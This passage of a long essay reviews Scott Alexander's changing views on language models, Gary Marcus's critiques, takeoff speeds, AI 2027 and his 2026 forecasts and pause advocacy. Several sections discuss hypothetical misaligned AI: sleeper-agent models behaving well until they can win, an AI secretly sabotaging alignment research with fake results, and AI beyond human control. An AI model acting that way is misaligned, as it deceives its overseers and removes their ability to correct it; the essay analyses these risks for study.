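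His follow-up the next day, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, argued that GPT-2 was a general pattern-recognition program that happened to take in and put out text, so anyone who could turn a problem into text could try GPT-2 on it. A machine learning researcher wrote to him that it was still "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served the resulting slurry. Alexander resisted the urge to reply that the researcher's mother was one too, though he thought that was true.

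He explained this by comparing plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word. A more careful one swaps a few words, and a better one rebuilds the sentence. The most careful keeps only the concept, and by then nobody calls it plagiarism. On this view, people also blend what they have experienced, just more finely than GPT-2 did.

It's a good argument against treating "pattern-matching" as an insult that settles the matter. It is weaker as a theory because it includes no way to measure how fine the blend is, so Alexander can attribute every failure to coarse blending and every success to finer blending. The comparison with the brain is also incomplete, because two systems can learn from the same kind of error and still work quite differently inside.

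### The chess game

Gwern Branwen, the essayist who had argued that tools turn into agents, trained GPT-2 further on poems and then on folk tunes written out as letters. Alexander asked him whether GPT-2 could learn chess. Millions of games exist as text, where "e2e4" means the pawn on e2 moves to e4, so a model might continue a game as it continues a sentence. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a version working within a week. Its only input was the list of moves so far.

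In *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, Alexander, who plays chess once every couple of years, describes beating GPT-2 in 26 moves. The model opened well because strong players' opening moves recur throughout the game records it was trained on. Alexander's weak play happened to resemble a standard opening called the Indian Game, and the model gave the standard replies. On move 13 it moved its queen to a5, where a queen often gives check, but Alexander's queen on e1 had a clear line to that square and he captured the piece. He lost a rook for nothing soon afterwards. The commenter ggreer, who worked out why the model blundered, checkmated it in 29 moves in another game.

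Another commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the program was predicting how the game would continue rather than trying to win. If one side has blundered, the most likely continuation may be more blunders, so the program's poor play didn't show everything it had learned. Alexander slightly overstated its range when he marvelled that "the same AI" could write poems, compose music and play chess, because each skill took a further round of training on its own kind of text. The learning method was general, though, which was already strange. Alexander asked himself how impressed to be and answered, "I still don't know."

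### Fluency without sense

The blogger Sarah Constantin thought GPT-2's text could fool people who weren't paying attention. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), she pointed out errors in OpenAI's samples, including unicorns that were named for their single horn but had four horns in the next sentence, and a morning mist that cleared as day turned to dusk. She noticed none of these errors when she skimmed. She concluded that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not careful attention or explicit reasoning. Alexander later used her evidence to argue the other side, since it also shows how much of their reading and talking people do without reasoning.

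Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, made the fullest case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He granted that it was fluent, kept to a topic and handled typing errors well, but he showed that it often got simple questions wrong. When one trophy was added to two on a table, it gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it answered 24 cookies. It gave fluent Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but Creole for someone from Mykonos. For a man from Delphi, it gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic" on three successive tries. It got about 20.6% right on a small benchmark Marcus had made.

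Marcus's explanation was that prediction is only part of understanding. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare somebody to a summer's day, but they understood him when he did. Someone who hears about the trophies keeps track of them, but a model can predict that some number comes next without doing so. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea, associated with John Locke, that a mind with little built in can learn nearly everything from experience. He wrote that the experiment had so far failed. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) instead proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

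His tests were fair, and they showed that GPT-2 didn't reliably understand what it wrote. But the verdict on Locke was premature. Radford and colleagues had just shown that performance was still rising with model size, so no one could tell from one model's failures where the rise would stop.

In a 2019 LessWrong post, a pseudonymous blogger who works on AI had already answered Marcus's earlier criticisms, using Marcus's own 2001 book. The book argued that some neural networks follow rules without anyone intending it, and that researchers should ask which designs succeed and why. GPT-2 wrote grammatical, stylish prose, so the blogger argued that either its design supplied the structure Marcus thought language needed, or good prose doesn't need that structure. The blogger thought linguists should be excited in both cases.

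About a year later the blogger stood by that point but took back some of the rest. Newer results from OpenAI had cast doubt on whether GPT-2's design, the transformer, was specially suited to language, because it also worked well on images, video and mathematics. The blogger had also exaggerated how closely the field had followed Marcus's advice, since Marcus wanted designers to build in what they knew, and transformers contain almost no built-in rules of language. These corrections weaken the essay but support Alexander's view, because if the design owes less to linguistics, more of the credit goes to learning.

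### Does size fix the mistakes?

GPT-3, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, followed in 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, argued that it still had no idea what it was talking about. In one test, they gave it a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." OpenAI had refused them access, so someone else ran their 157 tests.

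In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander ran Marcus's old prompts through a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He predicted that bigger models would keep fixing such errors, but allowed that Marcus might still be right that something essential was missing.

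The comparison is weaker than it looks because Alexander retested only failures, so the score could hardly go down, and because Marcus had found that answers to the same question varied between attempts. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Marcus thought the newer model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on people's instructions and ratings, not by enlarging it. If he was right, part of the improvement credited to size was due to this further training.

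Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that InstructGPT might be better still, but he saw no reason to think that either had gained a model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected they would, and he explained where they really disagreed in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022). He estimated, with a calculation he called irresponsible, that GPT-3 was perhaps a thousand times smaller than a brain. It reasoned better than GPT-2, which was a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, and he didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized version would fail.

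Alexander also doubted that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. A five-year-old he questioned scored 73% on Marcus's problems, compared with 63% for GPT-3. In the Soviet Union, the psychologist Alexander Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black ones and did not talk about what he had not seen. Scott Alexander took this to mean that people build logic out of simpler prediction, if their culture teaches them to, though the man may just have been unwilling to rely on what he was told. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on the theory.

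He gave a 90% chance that the first AI most people would call generally intelligent would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would also work without the hand-built symbolic parts that Marcus wanted, and only a 40% chance that it would need no further big changes of method.

Alexander did bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image models. To win, he needed a model to get at least three of five odd scenes right by June 2025, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. He claimed victory after three months, but outside graders found that only one of the five scenes was right. In June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five, as he reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, though it still failed on a more complicated picture of a fox. Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that it proved much.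 He argued that a model can learn prompts that have been public for years, and that GPT-4o couldn't draw a five-legged dog beside a three-headed bear and a one-armed person. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### After the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than drawing foxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP that month. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both companies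 supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

That answers Constantin's worry about skimming, because Lean checks every step of a proof. It also shows that systems developed from language models can do far more than Marcus's trophy and cookie examples suggested in 2020. If this is still pattern-matching, the term no longer tells us what such a system can't do. Researchers still argue about it, and *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (January 2026) describes a debate split into camps that seem unable to agree.

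The proofs don't show that predicting text was enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander lists two landmarks after the transformer. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. The other is training models to reason at length before they answer. Developers also reward models for reaching correct results, and give them tools for running code and checking their work. A proof checker is a rule-based symbolic program, so Marcus can fairly say this setup is a little like his hybrid, although he wanted symbols to be more central to the design. Nobody has produced such proofs with a model trained only to predict text, which is easily compatible with Alexander's 40% in 2022.

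His latest version of the argument doesn't depend on prediction being enough. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), he objects that "just predicting the next word" describes how a system learned and is a poor guide to what it is doing now. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. He also returns to predictive coding, saying that the way the brain learns is very similar, but not identical, to the way a language model does.

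The additions matter for AI risk as well as for the theory of mind. A model trained only to continue text has no obvious goals for the world. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it is more likely to produce the motives that Alexander had guessed in 2016 might emerge from training.

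## How the claims have fared since (2020 to December 2026)

Alexander closed Slate Star Codex in 2020 and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. He has returned to the claim about a slower takeoff more than any other in his 2020 paragraph, and he came to regret the word "slow".

### Gradual but not slow

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff speeds in several posts and eventually in a chat room. Alexander summarised the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (April 2022). He explained that in a gradual takeoff, people see the danger coming and can practise on weaker systems, but governments and companies share control in their usual disorganised way. In a sudden takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls everything, and the safety work must already be done. The shifts he reported in 2020, towards slower takeoffs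 and away from singletons, were therefore largely one shift, and an argument that weakens one tends to weaken the other.

Much of the dispute was about whether the evolution of humans is a good analogy for AI progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution produced slightly cleverer animals for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans took over the world. The step from chimps to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. He said companies, by contrast, are already trying hard to make AI useful and won't miss such easy gains. This persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the analogy.

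They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more and explodes if it produces 1.001. Alexander found this confusing and imagined Elon Musk editing his own brain, taking a year to find the first improvement, which adds one IQ point. The second would take longer if he had found the easiest one first, or less time if the extra point helped enough to make up for that. An intelligence explosion requires the added intelligence to outweigh the increasing difficulty. Alexander accepted that it might, but Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for a sudden jump between the two.

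Alexander declared the winner "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", based on the audience's reaction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Christiano's version stood at 69%, down about 4% after the debate. In a reader survey, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). That put it on Yudkowsky's side, so the result wasn't really similar to Metaculus's, although Alexander thought it was.

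In March 2023 he estimated the chance of catastrophe at "probably around 33%" and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) treats the problem as a race between an AI that wants to kill everyone and AIs that help people to stop it. The hostile AI has to invent its weapons in secret, while the helpful ones can have all the computing power, data and human cooperation they need. The helpful ones should therefore find a way to stop it before its weapons are ready, provided that some intermediate generations of AI come first. A sudden jump in capability would remove those generations, and they would be useless if they were sleeper agents, behaving well only until they could win.

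Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander called his earlier use of "slow takeoff" a mistake, comparing such a takeoff to the face of Everest, which is gradual but steep. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had modelled the kind of takeoff that Alexander used to call slow. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with superintelligence following within another year.

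A sample calculation in the post explains why the end goes so fast:

1. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling costs 40,000 researcher-years.
2. Later doublings are harder. Suppose that by the time AI reaches human level they cost 100 times as much, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. With a tenth of the computing power that trained it, a company could run 100 million copies.
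4. Four million researcher-years divided among 100 million researchers is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The calculation rounds this up to roughly a month.

The last step assumes that the work divides neatly, but some of it has to wait for long training runs or new chips. Davidson's full model accounts for both constraints. Alexander tried its interactive version and could remove the explosion only with settings that seemed unlike real economies. But the model's "conservative" preset also removed it, and he couldn't find out why.

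A gradual takeoff could also come sooner than a sudden one. If weak AI speeds up research a little and better AI speeds it up more, each stage arrives earlier than it would if humans did all the work until a single breakthrough. By 2023, Alexander still expected gradual progress but no longer thought it would be slow.

### *AI 2027*

In October 2024 Alexander began volunteering part-time for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year. The group published its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he had done some of the writing and publicity but none of the forecasting. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Alexander's own median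 estimate was later, and he suggested reading the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains why Kokotajlo's team expected a fast takeoff. Sceptics expect takeoff to last decades because computing power will hold back AI, and factories and regulations will hold back everything else. The team replied that cleverer researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of the progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, and most AI researchers they surveyed said that AI assistants would make their work somewhat faster even without more computing power. The team expected these gains to compound, so that takeoff would last about a year and happen mostly inside data centres, while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

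A takeoff lasting a year is moderate on Bostrom's scale, so Alexander could help with this scenario and still hold to his 2020 phrase, "not-super-fast takeoffs". The scenario fits much less well with his move away from singletons. He now compared having superintelligence to being the only one with nuclear weapons, and worried about what China might do if America were three months ahead. Freely available models, a year or two behind the best, would be no check on an explosion that is over in that time. In the ending where people keep control of AI, power goes to a few dozen technology bosses and American officials. They are too divided to form a proper dictatorship, but this is still far from a world of many rivals.

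Alexander remained sceptical of one part of the scenario, in which superintelligent planners convert industry in about one year. During the Second World War, the American government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later Willow Run was producing a bomber an hour. He admitted that he had only "vague heuristics" against people who had researched the question.

The scenario also impressed people who were more pessimistic than Alexander. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praised its emphasis on AI improving AI. But it judged that paths through superintelligence currently looked doomed, and recommended investing in a future where humans have to solve their problems themselves. By then, people who expected gradual progress and people who expected sudden jumps could agree on much of the story and still disagree about whether anyone would survive.

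### His forecasts in 2026

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when there would be enough computing power for artificial general intelligence (AGI), using yardsticks such as the human brain. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander wrote that this "no longer seems plausible". Cotra had expected the effective computing power available for training, which counts both better chips and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Davidson's model, rerun with the newer numbers, gives AGI in 2030.

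Alexander thought that Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He counted only two changes in trend, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one around 2024, when models that reason before answering began to manage longer tasks. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That hadn't happened, but he was right that 2050 was too late. LessWrong users went on arguing about how much credit the method deserves. In the discussion around *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, one view is that Cotra's mistake doesn't invalidate her approach. A less favorable view is that the approach has some value if people use it privately and remember its limits.

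In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander considered how soon a new kind of AI might arrive if AGI does need one. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for time *t* has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of going on for another *x*. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine more years (9/18), and a 25% chance within three (9/12 = 75% that it hasn't happened yet). For an advance as big as deep learning, sixteen years old by his count, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule uses no information about AI beyond these dates, and the answer depends on which past advances you count. It works well enough as a reply to people who are sure that a new paradigm is decades away.

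His fullest statement is Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimated what would follow:

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
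| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| AI could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| Humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

He called the third row "Bostromian superintelligence". His median of ten years falls between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs, so he has kept the 2020 update on speed and, if anything, strengthened it. But the first two rows show that he expected AI to outdo the best humans before ordinary offices had finished adopting human-level AI, so a takeoff that lasts years could still surprise most people.

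### Agents that do bounded tasks

Drexler had expected a large collection of specialised services. In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he wrote that his general picture of how people would develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

The idea of one system per job has held up worst. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. Alexander's 2019 example, a translation app that only translates, is no longer the obvious way to picture advanced AI.

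The same experiment also partly supports Drexler, because specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and the general model worked as part of a larger system on a task that people had set. Today's systems are agents in that they choose their own steps, but mostly within assignments from others, whereas Bostrom's agent had its own goal for the whole world. Branwen was right that people would want agents. Alexander couldn't settle in 2019 whether strong agents would stay within their assignments, and that question remains open.

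### Two leaders, and how fast they are moving

No company has a decisive lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's best public model had roughly tied Anthropic's on its combined index of benchmarks. This is weak support for Alexander's move away from singletons, because *AI 2027* also has close rivals until the intelligence explosion. If AI research speeds itself up, a lead of a few weeks could grow into one that nobody can close, and a tie beforehand is little evidence of whether that will happen.

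The evidence on speed is more worrying for him. In February 2026 he thought that AI improving AI had "barely begun to have effects". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

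Christiano's side can point out that they predicted this, with AI doing a growing share of the research before it does all of it. But a smooth rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show how long the remaining automation will take. The tasks that agents still fail may hold everything up, as the sceptics expect, or the pace may jump once people are no longer needed for any step. Either is compatible with a gradual approach to human level. In Davidson's model, AI takes years to climb to human level and then a year or less to reach superintelligence.

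Also in November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In June, Alexander had mostly deferred to this group's forecasts, siding with its later estimates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. His median of 2034 is therefore partly based on forecasts the group has since abandoned. The group's main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That evidence bears on the speed of AI's self-improvement, which Alexander had called one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

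### Has the extra effort made AI safer?

Alexander's 2020 optimism rested partly on the growing effort to address AI risk. In June 2026, he estimated a 50% chance that the first AIs beyond human control would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursued safety only as far as normal business incentives encouraged. With the effort companies were actually making, he put the chance at 20%. He thought that having a really good team with years and plenty of computing power, rather than a rushed and neglected one, would lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

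He based the lower figure on an updated version of the race from 2023. Millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what people intend it to want, if they work on it for what feels to them like centuries. His optimism therefore depends on the AI not secretly sabotaging the research. He argued that a misaligned AI would want good alignment research for itself, to pass its own goals on to its successor, and would have to show people fake results. Keeping two sets of results would be harder to hide than simply not trying hard.

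The 20% is lower than the 33% of 2023, but it covers only the elimination of humanity. If humanity isn't eliminated, Alexander saw a 30% chance that its potential would be permanently curtailed by partly misaligned AI, by an abhorrent regime that controls the AI, or by a war or engineered plague along the way. The combined chance of either outcome is 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%). He also wondered whether he had become attached to 20% because it "doesn't sound too high or too low".

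METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the best outside check on what the effort has achieved. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it thought this was more because the models weren't capable enough than because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is a problem for the 2020 argument, because safety that depends on limited ability won't last as models become more capable, and the companies are working to make them so. More effort may still have improved monitoring and the understanding of what goes wrong, but it hasn't yet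 produced the result Alexander was hopeful about.

### Acceptance, and the bans he once laughed at

His claim that more people accept AI risk has held up best. In 2015 he had to search for eminent AI researchers willing to say that the danger was real. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). That figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and signing a letter is easier than slowing down one's own project, but the letter does show that many people who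 build AI share the fear.

Acceptance of AI risk has also revived an idea that Alexander used to reject. In 2015 he wholeheartedly agreed with sceptics that only an idiot would demand a ban on AI research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on existential risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that this could cover AI that people already use.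 The bill has not become law.

Rationalists disagree among themselves about all this. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its main premise than Yudkowsky and Soares were. The reviewer thought this was too forgiving and argued that details matter even when a book draws attention to AI risk. The reviewer added that more mainstream safety organisations regard the book's policies as impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy.

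By June 2026 Alexander was "nervously but committedly" supporting activism for a pause. His view had changed since 2015, but so had the situation. In 2015 he had agreed that AI was nowhere near human level, and a ban then would have restricted researchers whose programs threatened nobody. By 2026 he saw a 40% chance that America and China would agree to a well-designed pause before AI passed the point where humans could stop it, but only a 15% chance that talks would succeed if America proposed them immediately. He also estimated that during a thirty-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance each of destroying itself through bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline, which together come close to the 20% risk he assigned to AI. He still thought a pause was probably worth it, and that a five-year pause was an easy choice.

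He was less hopeful about stopping altogether, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let small groups outside anyone's control race ahead. The pause he had in mind is closer to the employees' letter than to the Sanders and Casar bill. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would hold training to an agreed pace, slow enough for researchers to test each generation of AI thoroughly before its release. He thought this might gain 20 to 50 years.
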